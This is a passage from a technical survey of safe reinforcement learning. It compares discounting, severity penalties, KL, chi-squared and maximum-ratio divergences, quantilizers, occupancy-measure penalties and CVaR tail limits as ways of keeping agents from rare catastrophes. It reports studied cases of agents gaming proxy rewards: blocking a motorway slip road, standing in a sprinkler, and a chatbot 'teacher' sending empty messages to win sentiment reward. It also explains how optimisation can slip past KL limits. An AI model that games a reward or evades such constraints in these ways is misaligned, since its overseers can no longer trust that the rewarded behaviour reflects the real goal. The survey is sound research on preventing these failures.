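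Dropping the discount gives ruin the same weight whenever it happens. This requires either runs that end or a one-time penalty for ruin, since a penalty repeated at every step of an endless run would add up to infinity. If runs have a fixed length, harm that appears after the last step is still not counted. For example, if the agent starts a slow leak at step 900 and the building floods a day later, after the run has ended, the run would look safe.

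Training can also use both discounted and undiscounted risk. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) points out that the discounted risk never exceeds the undiscounted risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. Discounting is still useful in training because the algorithm provably converges when risk and reward have the same discount and the number of states is finite. The paper therefore suggests learning with the discounted risk and using the undiscounted risk to decide when the policy has become too dangerous, which requires the agent to maintain two risk estimates for every state.

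A limit of exactly zero avoids the discounting problem in principle. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that in deterministic systems, a run that fails at step t has a discounted risk of γ^t, so the risk is zero only if the run never fails. But a learning algorithm works with estimates, and it would have to distinguish a discounted risk of 0.00004 from zero.

### Weighting ruin by its severity

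The more serious reply is that a loss of 1 was too small. If ruin is a million times worse than an ordinary mishap, its loss should be a million, and even a small probability of it will then dominate the average. Expected-value reasoning normally handles rare disasters this way, and the arithmetic above does not refute it.

In version B, the new policy raises the probability of ruin by about 0.0001 per run. Suppose the training update that produces this change also earns 1 extra point of reward per run elsewhere. The update then lowers expected reward overall only if the penalty for ruin exceeds about 10,100 points, compared with about 11 in version A. The rarer the gate, the larger the penalty must be to outweigh the same gain.

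If the agent can adjust its behaviour at the gate independently of its behaviour elsewhere, rarity matters much less. An agent that chooses the best action in every state compares the penalty with what the ruinous action earns at the gate, and the result is the same however often the gate appears. The relevant delay is also shorter, because it runs from the decision to the harm rather than from the start of the run.

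Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use this reasoning to calculate a sufficient penalty when the environment is deterministic. They assume that once the agent passes the point of no return, it reaches an unsafe state within H steps and stays there, losing C at every step. An unsafe action can therefore earn at most r_max for H steps before the losses begin. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe for ever, earning at least r_min per step. The safe action is better if

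C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H is 10, the look-ahead Thomas and colleagues used in their experiments with simulated robots, and about 23,000 when H is 1,000. Massiani and colleagues likewise prove that some finite penalty is always enough if the time to failure has an upper bound, and that larger penalties do no harm in theory. The penalty they derive also grows exponentially with that time, so it becomes "extremely large" for a short-sighted agent.

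In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derive a penalty threshold for environments that involve chance, without discounting. If the penalty exceeds (R_max − R_min) · D/C, the best policy also has the lowest achievable probability of ruin. D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, for any policy and starting state. C is now the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely, with each pair of policies compared in the state where they differ most. If rewards span 1 point, D is 1,000 and C is 0.01, the threshold is 100,000. When the agent's choices barely affect the outcome, C approaches zero and the threshold grows without limit.

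Large penalties can make training harder. In a small grid world where the agent had to avoid a lava square, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties lengthened training, but penalties that were too small left the policy unsafe. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems.

Severity also has a more limited role in a constraint than in a penalty. If ruin is the only cost, multiplying that cost by M under a limit d has the same effect as lowering the limit to d/M. If ordinary mishaps count toward the same limit, M sets the rate at which the agent may trade them against ruin. With d = 25 and M = 1,000, a policy with no other costs may still ruin 2.5 percent of runs. To hold ruin to one run in a million, M would have to be 25 million.

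The severity must also be finite. If ruin has an infinite cost, every policy with any chance of ruin has an infinite expected cost, so the average can no longer rank a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin as better than an even chance. *SteinGate* instead clips each run's cost at the budget, which keeps the cost bounded but treats a run slightly over the budget the same as an irreparable one.

A severity weight also multiplies an estimate that may be zero. Suppose ruin costs 1 million in version B, which makes the new policy's true expected cost about 99 per run. A sample of 1,000 runs would contain no ruin about 90 percent of the time, giving an estimate of 0, and would otherwise give an estimate of 1,000 or more. Raising the cost of ruin makes the nonzero estimates larger but doesn't make the sample more likely to contain a ruin.

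Above all, the designer has to know which outcome to penalize. Thomas and colleagues require the engineer to list the unsafe states, though not to identify every point of no return. An average divergence constraint needs no such list, which is much of its appeal, but without one it has no severity to multiply. An engineer who knew about the gate could give its divergence extra weight. Multiplying it by about 15 in version A, or 15,000 in version B, would bring the new policy up to the limit of 0.01. But that engineer could also simply block the ruinous action.

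## The case for a stricter divergence

Some researchers think the problem lies more in the KL divergence than in the averaging. KL uses the logarithm of probability ratios, which compresses large ones, so it increases only slightly when a policy makes a nearly impossible event merely unlikely. The chi-squared divergence and the maximum ratio increase much more. A designer can use either one without listing the catastrophic states, as long as the reference policy rarely reaches them.

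### How far a rare event can rise

Suppose an event has probability q under the reference policy and a higher probability p under the new one. The cheapest way to raise it is to scale down every other outcome by the same factor. The smallest possible divergences are then

KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−q))

χ² = (p−q)² / (q(1−q))

maximum ratio = p/q

The Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable order, put the three on a common scale. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the maximum ratio. A budget of 1 nat therefore means a KL of 1, a chi-squared divergence of e−1 (about 1.72) or a maximum ratio of e (about 2.72). Solving for p gives the highest probability that each budget allows:

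| Probability under the reference policy | KL of 1 nat | Chi-squared of 1.72 | Maximum ratio of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.22 | 0.042 | 0.0027 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.095 | 0.0013 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.059 | 0.000041 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.043 | 0.0000013 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |

Under the KL budget, the probability of a one-in-a-billion event can rise to 5.9 percent. A chi-squared limit holds it to about 0.004 percent, and a limit on the maximum ratio keeps it below three in a billion. The event's rarity hardly matters under KL. Making it a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², only about halves the probability it can reach. The same change lowers the chi-squared ceiling a thousandfold, because that ceiling is proportional to the square root of the event's original probability, q.

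A KL budget of about 0.0004 nats would also keep the one-in-a-billion event at 0.004 percent. But if the reference policy chose between two options with equal probability, that budget would let the agent raise the probability of the better one only to 51.4 percent. Each of the three budgets in the table lets the agent take the better option every time. A stricter divergence can therefore limit the probability of rare events while leaving the agent some freedom in common ones.

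That freedom shrinks when the budget covers a long run. If the agent faces 1,000 such coin tosses and shifts them all equally, a KL of 1 nat over the run allows a probability of 52.2 percent for the better option, chi-squared allows 51.6 percent, and the maximum ratio allows only 50.05 percent. The maximum ratio is strictest because it applies to the least favourable run, in which all the small increases multiply together.

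In the gate example, reversing the choice at the gate gives a chi-squared divergence of about 979, compared with a KL of 6.78. Averaged over all steps, chi-squared is 0.098 in version A, well over a limit of 0.01, but only 0.000098 in version B, which is under the limit. Chi-squared works better when it compares whole runs. Version B's chi-squared is then about 0.098, which exceeds the limit, while its KL is only 0.0007. The maximum ratio at the gate is 990 in both versions because it is not averaged.

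Chi-squared works best when the policy itself makes a rare event common. In the earlier side-path example, where KL under the new policy was 0.135 per step, chi-squared is about 81,000. But if the gate appears rarely enough in the environment, the policy change still stays under any fixed chi-squared limit.

### When the harm has no upper limit

The table covers only how often an event happens. If its severity can also grow, a limit on KL divergence may provide no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. If rewards under the reference policy have such a distribution, then for any target mean and any KL limit above zero, some other reward distribution exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

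The proof moves a small amount of probability onto extreme outcomes. Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³. The new policy raises that probability to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the mean reward however large t is. With t = 1,000, the probability rises from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.00001, and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The ratio of new to old probability is far larger in the second case, but KL multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by the new probability, which shrinks faster than the logarithm grows.

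Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If errors in the reward model make its scores heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no more useful than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Applying KL to occupancy measures does not remove this weakness.

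The same mathematics applies to losses. If losses under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy within any positive KL limit can have an arbitrarily large expected loss. A chi-squared limit prevents this when the loss has finite variance, because the change in the mean is at most the square root of the product of χ² and the variance. In the example above, chi-squared rises from 100,000 to 100 million as t grows. For a tail such as t^(−1.5), whose variance is infinite, chi-squared falls towards zero as KL does, so a chi-squared limit also allows arbitrarily large expected losses. If losses are never negative and have a finite mean under the reference policy, a maximum ratio of M keeps the new policy's expected loss to at most M times the reference policy's.

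KL works better when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that bounding KL then bounds the mean, and that the change in the mean goes to zero as KL does. If the reward model's errors are also independent of a reply's true value, and that value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit. They think real errors are probably not independent, since other researchers have found that optimising hard against small reward models makes true quality fall.

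To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of replies would have raised the divergence by 13.35 nats and the mean score by only about 0.026.

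These results make catastrophic Goodhart less likely for those two reward models. But a few tens of thousands of samples are too few to show what happens at probabilities near one in a billion, and the search covered only a small part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores are also no evidence that the harm from a bad action is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward to a fixed range would remove the problem with KL, but would also leave the agent with no reason to avoid a huge loss.

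### Quantilizers

A quantilizer applies the maximum-ratio limit. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designer chooses a reference distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, its estimate of how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top fraction f of the distribution.

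Actions in the top fraction become 1/f times as likely as before, and all others get probability zero. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/f) · Σ Q(a) · c(a)

where P is the quantilizer's distribution and Q is the reference distribution. An agent that chooses from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and one that chooses from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times. The designer does not need to know the cost function, because the inequality holds for every non-negative one. (The same limit on ratios underlies CVaR, the mean loss in the worst fraction of runs.)

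Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this cost guarantee has a higher expected utility. This is because, if no action may become more than 1/f times as likely, a strategy maximizes expected utility by giving each action as much probability as the limit allows, starting with the highest-ranked, until all the probability is used.

A related method is to draw n plans from the reference distribution and carry out the one with the highest score. The agent can carry out only a plan it has drawn, so its chance of carrying out any given plan is at most n times that plan's reference probability. This limit therefore holds even in untested situations.

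However, the guarantee is relative to the reference distribution. At the gate, the reference policy takes the ruinous action with probability 0.001. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 would take it with probability at most 0.01, but one with f = 0.001 could take it every time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of distribution and behave poorly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility.

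Quantilizers also do badly in repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires nine steps in a row, each of which the reference policy takes with probability 0.1. The sequence has probability 10⁻⁹, but a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10 percent at every step could complete it every time. To keep the original guarantee, the agent would have to choose among complete plans, which limits how much it can improve on the reference policy over a long run.

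### Comparing the states that policies reach

Changing the divergence achieves little if a designer applies it to the wrong distributions. Small differences in action probabilities can add up over many steps and lead the agent to quite different states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose a chi-squared penalty on the difference between occupancy measures, instead of the usual KL penalty on action probabilities.

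They aim to prevent reward hacking. They assume that the designer has only a proxy reward, which has correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower mean true reward than the reference policy.

Let Δ_true and Δ_proxy be the new policy's gains over the reference policy in mean true and proxy reward, and let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of those rewards under the reference policy. The theorem states that

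Δ_true/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [Δ_proxy/σ_proxy − √((1−r²) · χ²)]

where χ² compares the new policy's occupancy measure with the reference policy's. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, for example, a proxy gain of more than 0.6 standard deviations guarantees some true gain.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy reward minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1−r². When the occupancy measure changes, the mean of this difference can change by at most √((1−r²) · χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come with a gain in true reward.

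The theorem leads to the training objective of maximising the proxy reward minus λ · √χ², where λ = σ_proxy · √(1−r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The theorem applies only if the new policy avoids every state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, and it does not guarantee that improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which both rewards could rise but the bound never exceeds zero.

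They also prove that no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee, whether it uses KL, chi-squared or any other f-divergence. In the counterexample, the agent can move from a good state to a bad state but can never return. The proxy wrongly gives the bad state a higher reward. At each step, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1−γ, and the new policy leaves it with probability 2(1−γ).

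With γ = 0.99, the probability of leaving the good state rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and the KL divergence in that state is only 0.004 nats. With γ = 0.999, the divergence is 0.0004 nats. In both cases the discounted share of time in the good state falls by about a third. As γ approaches 1, the difference in action probabilities shrinks to zero but the difference in occupancy does not, so the gain in proxy reward eventually outweighs any penalty of this kind.

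Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments where optimising the proxy alone goes wrong:

- In traffic control, a few autonomous cars influence the traffic around them. The proxy rewards average speed, and the true reward is shorter commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars block a motorway slip road so that traffic on the main road can move freely.
- In pandemic control, the policy sets lockdown rules. The proxy leaves out their political cost.
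- In glucose monitoring, the policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy emphasises the price of insulin, and the true reward measures the patient's health.
- In RLHF, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.

They estimated occupancy divergences with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

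| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
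| Chi-squared on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In glucose monitoring, the action penalties did not improve on the reference policy. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, stay close to the reference policy's action probabilities, and still push patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Both penalties on state-action occupancy prevented this and achieved most of the improvement possible from training on the true reward.

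Most of that improvement came from comparing occupancy measures. Switching from KL on actions to KL on state-action occupancy raised the glucose score from −73.4 to −48.9, and then switching to chi-squared raised it only to −47.6. In the pandemic environment, KL on state occupancy did best. Chi-squared had a clearer advantage in the grid world, and across the environments it tended to work over a wider range of penalty strengths.

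The experiments measured mean reward, and the failures the penalty prevented were common. Blocked slip roads and unhealthy glucose levels occur throughout the unpenalised runs.

### Still an average

The theorem has the same limitation, because Δ_true is a change in a mean. Suppose that in version B of the gate example, rewards away from the gate have a standard deviation of 1 point per step, ruin subtracts 1,000 points, and the proxy includes everything except ruin. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is then about 0.99995, so the theorem gives a recommended penalty weight λ of only about 0.01.

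Suppose an update reverses the choice at the gate and also gains 0.001 points per step elsewhere through small changes in behaviour. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 0.01, so the penalty is about 0.0001 points and the objective rises. The theorem guarantees that the mean true reward rises too. By the definition above, the update is not reward hacking, but it makes ruin nearly 1,000 times as likely.

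If ruin reduced the true reward by a million points instead, the correlation would fall to about 0.1 and λ would rise to about 1, enough to reject the update. But the designer would need to know the correlation to set λ this way. In a sample with no ruin, the proxy and true reward are identical, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. The designer therefore has to allow for unseen disasters when choosing λ, much as a designer using an expected-cost limit has to choose a severity.

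Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) address part of this problem in a follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train a policy against an adversary that picks the worst reward with the assumed correlation r to the proxy. Their objective again combines the proxy reward with a chi-squared penalty, but the penalty has an extra factor of 1/r. At r = 0.3, the value they used for traffic, the penalty's weight is more than three times as large.

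In the environments they tested, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and competitive true rewards. They also point out that the earlier experiments chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer would not have. Their own method picks r by its worst-case result, but that result is still an average over the states the policy visits, and it still depends on a correlation that nobody can measure exactly.

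The adversary can set rewards freely for state-action pairs that the reference policy never reaches, so in theory the agent should avoid them entirely. In practice, the penalty depends on an estimate of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained its ratio-estimating network too little, and that its policies sometimes visited such pairs. Longer training reduced those visits substantially. Liu and colleagues excluded runs containing these pairs when calculating worst-case rewards, and reported the share of visits to them separately.

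Longer training may not be enough for rare states. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the network found no unvisited pairs and its outputs stayed small. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network may have missed rare events, and they leave the problem open. Their error bound for the estimated ratio doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the average error over the reference policy's visits. A large error at a gate that comes up once in 10 million steps would hardly change that average. The bound also shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data.

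In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) question whether an occupancy penalty can separate good changes from bad ones. They compared three policies in each of four grid worlds: a frozen safe policy, one that exploited a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. They tested both KL and chi-squared penalties with two ways of making the policies random, using ten training runs for each combination.

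In 9 of the 16 combinations, no run had a suitable penalty strength. Chi-squared did somewhat better than KL in two of the grid worlds. But neither ever worked in another, where the agent collects diamonds and can flip a switch that inflates the reward for rocks. A penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the useful improvement. The test ranked only three fixed policies, so a penalised agent might still have found a good compromise between them.

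Opryshko and colleagues propose screening the training data instead. Their agent forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from a new experience, scores both forecasts with its current estimate of reward, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lower the score. This method works without a reference policy, but its initial data must be free of reward hacking.

Work on learning directly from preference data also supports chi-squared penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a mainly theoretical paper by Huang and colleagues (2024) that proposes chi-squared as a better-founded alternative to KL for language models. All of this work still depends on a trustworthy reference policy.

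### When the reference policy is an imitation

The reference policy for a language model is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping an agent close to this model may not keep it close to the people the model imitates.

Training an imitator makes KL(trusted‖imitator) small, which ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what trusted people do, but not that it gives very low probability to what they would never do. Suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the new policy are identical and take it with probability 0.005. Then KL(new‖imitator) is zero and KL(trusted‖imitator) is only about 0.005, but KL(new‖trusted) is infinite.

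The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then switches to maximising the reward. If describing the event and the switch takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

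No data from before the event can distinguish the two hypotheses, so the imitator cannot rule out the second. Once the event occurs, an agent can switch to pursuing the reward near-optimally with a one-time increase in KL divergence of roughly Δ bits. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. This effect is extremely slow, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

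A KL budget of 20.7 nats, or 30 bits, is enough for an agent to always perform a behaviour that has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference policy. To see how an agent would use budgets of about this size, Cohen and colleagues trained one to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent earned a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and each 256-token conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

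The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. This made the student more likely to reply with empty messages, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because Mixtral readily continued the pattern once the first few messages were empty. The 20-nat agent also stopped leaving blank lines between messages, which made room for more empty replies. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose Mixtral's own teaching over the 20-nat agent's 88.7 percent of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7 percent of the time.

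A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour with a one-in-22,000 chance certain. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. The budget averages only 0.04 nats per token over the conversation, and the effect was no weaker in longer conversations. They therefore recommend judging the total KL over a whole conversation instead of the KL per token.

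The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited silence, a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out. But the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it earns a high reward, and silence is simple for a different reason. The agent was also a bad teacher rather than a disastrous one. The experiment was small, with three agents on the larger budget and four on the smaller. The researchers discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

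Total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best for the flawed reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. Total variation ignores ratios, so a limit of 0.01 lets an event rise from zero to 1 percent. A cap on the maximum ratio would prevent the large amplification that their argument against KL relies on. With a cap of 10, a behaviour that has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the imitator can rise only to 10⁻⁸. But if the imitator wrongly gives a catastrophic action a probability of 1 percent in an unfamiliar situation, the same cap allows 10 percent.

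The proposed remedy is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder. If the true description of the trusted policy is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same KL divergence of the trusted policy.

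An action that the trusted policy never takes has probability zero under the imitator, so a finite KL limit forbids it. The guarantee holds with high probability if the designer makes the set large enough, but a larger set produces more disagreement and more requests for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of models, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.

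The remedy also requires that the trusted policy never take the ruinous action. If the trusted policy takes it even once in a billion times, a KL limit of 1 nat still lets the new policy take it up to 5.9 percent of the time.

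## The case for constraining the tail

A tail constraint applies only to the worst runs, so low-loss runs can't offset high-loss ones as they do under a limit on expected loss. The most common version limits CVaR (conditional value at risk), the mean loss in the worst given fraction of runs. It protects well against failures that make up much of that fraction. For a much rarer failure, a CVaR limit is just a stricter limit on expected loss.

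### Value at risk and CVaR

Let X be the total loss of a run and α the fraction of runs that count as the tail. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that separates the tail from the rest:

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ 1 − α

If α is 0.05 and VaR is 30, at most 5 percent of runs lose more than 30. A limit on VaR is therefore a chance constraint. It doesn't matter to VaR whether those runs lose 31 or 31 million. CVaR averages over them:

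CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) · ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from 0 to α

(Many papers use α for the share of runs outside the tail, so their CVaR at 0.95 is the mean of the worst 5 percent.)

Depending on the size of the tail, CVaR can tell apart the three policies from an earlier example that all have a mean cost of 10:

| Policy | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10 in every run | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
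| Cost of 100 in 1 run out of 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of 100,000 in 1 run out of 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

With a 10 percent tail, CVaR still treats a cost of 100 in one run out of 10 and a cost of 100,000 in one run out of 10,000 as equally bad.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that is easier to optimise:

CVaR_α(X) = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(X − η, 0)] }

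A small increase in η raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(X > η)/α times that amount. For a continuous loss, the two effects balance when a fraction α of runs have a loss above η, which makes η the value at risk. The second term then adds the average amount by which the losses in those runs exceed η.

In the gate example, X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For η between 0 and 1, the expression in braces is η + (p/α)(1 − η). This is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end, and CVaR is the smaller of p/α and 1. With a tail of 5 percent:

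| | Ruin per run | Expected loss | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, reference policy | 0.01 percent | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Version A, new policy | 9.4 percent | 0.094 | 1 | 1 |
| Version B, reference policy | 0.00001 percent | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| Version B, new policy | 0.0099 percent | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.002 |

In version A, the new policy meets an expected-loss limit of 0.1, but its CVaR of 1 exceeds any CVaR limit below 1. In version B, its CVaR is 0.002, well below a limit of 0.1.

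These figures depend on the full definition. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) uses a common shortcut, the mean of all losses at or above VaR, which is correct for continuous losses such as trading results. In version B, however, VaR is 0 and every run loses at least 0, so the shortcut averages every run and gives the ordinary mean of 0.0001.

### Failures rarer than the tail

If losses are never negative and at most a fraction α of runs have any loss, the tail contains every loss there is, and

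CVaR_α(X) = E[X]/α

Limiting CVaR to d is then the same as limiting the expected loss to α · d. With a tail of 5 percent, this is 20 times stricter than limiting the expected loss to d, but CVaR still ranks policies in the same order as expected loss. To limit ruin to one run in a million, the CVaR limit would have to be 0.00002.

Ordinary mishaps make the problem worse, because they take up most of the tail. Suppose one run in ten has a mishap with a loss of 1, and an update adds a catastrophe with a loss of 100 in one run out of 10,000. The worst 5 percent of runs then consists of 99.8 percent mishaps and 0.2 percent catastrophes, and CVaR rises from 1 to about 1.2. If the same update also reduces the loss from each mishap to 0.8, CVaR falls back to about 1. Milder mishaps inside the tail can therefore still offset the catastrophe, although low-loss runs outside it no longer can.

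A designer could choose a smaller tail. With α = 0.0001, the new policy in version B has a CVaR of about 0.99. But a sample of 1,000 runs would include, on average, only 0.1 runs from that tail. If α were below one in 10 million, both policies would have a CVaR of 1. The best α lies between the two policies' probabilities of ruin, which the designer doesn't know.

Changing the shape of the weighting doesn't avoid this. Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR by giving each level of loss its own weight:

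ρ(X) = ∫ φ(u) · VaR_u(X) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weights φ(u) average 1 and never decrease as losses get worse. Equal weights give the mean, while CVaR gives a weight of 1/α to the worst fraction α of losses and 0 to the rest. Other choices increase the weight gradually. But a loss of 1 with probability p contributes at most p times the largest weight, so if that weight is finite, a rare enough ruin still adds almost nothing to the total.

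### Protection against wrong probabilities

CVaR has a second interpretation that makes a better argument for it. It equals the highest mean loss under any distribution of runs that makes no run more than 1/α times as likely as before:

CVaR_α(X) = max { E_Q[X] : Q(run) ≤ P(run)/α for every run }

To find this maximum, one gives the worst runs as much probability as the limit allows, until the total reaches 1. That uses up exactly the worst fraction α. (A quantilizer does the same with the best actions.)

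A CVaR limit with a 5 percent tail therefore caps the expected loss even if the designer has underestimated the probability of the worst runs by a factor of up to 20. For example, if the designer estimates CVaR in a simulator and the gate comes up 15 times as often in reality, the real expected loss is still at most the simulated CVaR, provided the rest of the simulator is accurate. The limit doesn't protect against a gate that the simulator leaves out, because the gate's simulated probability is zero and multiplying it by 20 still gives zero.

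If no run is more than 20 times as likely under a new policy as under the reference policy, the new policy's expected loss is at most the reference policy's CVaR at 5 percent. This bound can be much tighter than 20 times the reference policy's mean loss, but the designer has to measure the reference policy's tail to use it.

### Training a policy on its worst runs

For a fixed η, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula contains only an expected value, which an algorithm can estimate from sampled runs. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, therefore treat η as an extra variable and combine the formula with a Lagrangian method. In outline, training repeats three adjustments:

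1. Raise η if more than a fraction α of runs cost more than η, and lower it if fewer do.
2. Change the policy to earn more reward and to reduce the excess over η, weighted by λ.
3. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above the limit, and lower it if it is below.

The excess over η isn't a sum of separate costs for each step. If η is 95, a further cost of 10 adds 5 to the excess when the accumulated cost is already 90, and nothing when it is 20. The best action can therefore depend on the accumulated cost, so researchers add it to the state. In its proof, *SteinGate* then replaces the per-step costs with a single cost at the end of the run, which depends on the total of the original costs. This makes the tail risk an ordinary expected cost on a larger set of states, so bounds like CPO's apply.

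A larger state doesn't make CVaR consistent over time. Suppose 2 percent of runs lead to a fork and all other runs cost nothing. At the fork, the agent can accept a sure cost of 50 or take a gamble that costs 100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. At the start, the worst 5 percent of runs includes every run that reaches the fork, so CVaR is the mean cost divided by 0.05. This gives 20 for the sure cost and 12 for the gamble, so the best plan is to gamble. At the fork, the worst 5 percent of the gamble's outcomes all cost 100, so the sure cost of 50 looks better.

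An agent trained on CVaR from the start of the run sticks to the original plan and takes risks. In situations rarer than the tail, it optimizes only the average, although a designer would most want caution there.

One alternative is to apply CVaR again at every step, treating the remaining risk as that step's loss. This removes the inconsistency but magnifies risks that unfold in stages. At the gate, the 20-fold weighting applies once when the gate appears and again when the policy picks its action. In version B, the reference policy's risk is therefore about 0.00004, 20 times its ordinary CVaR.

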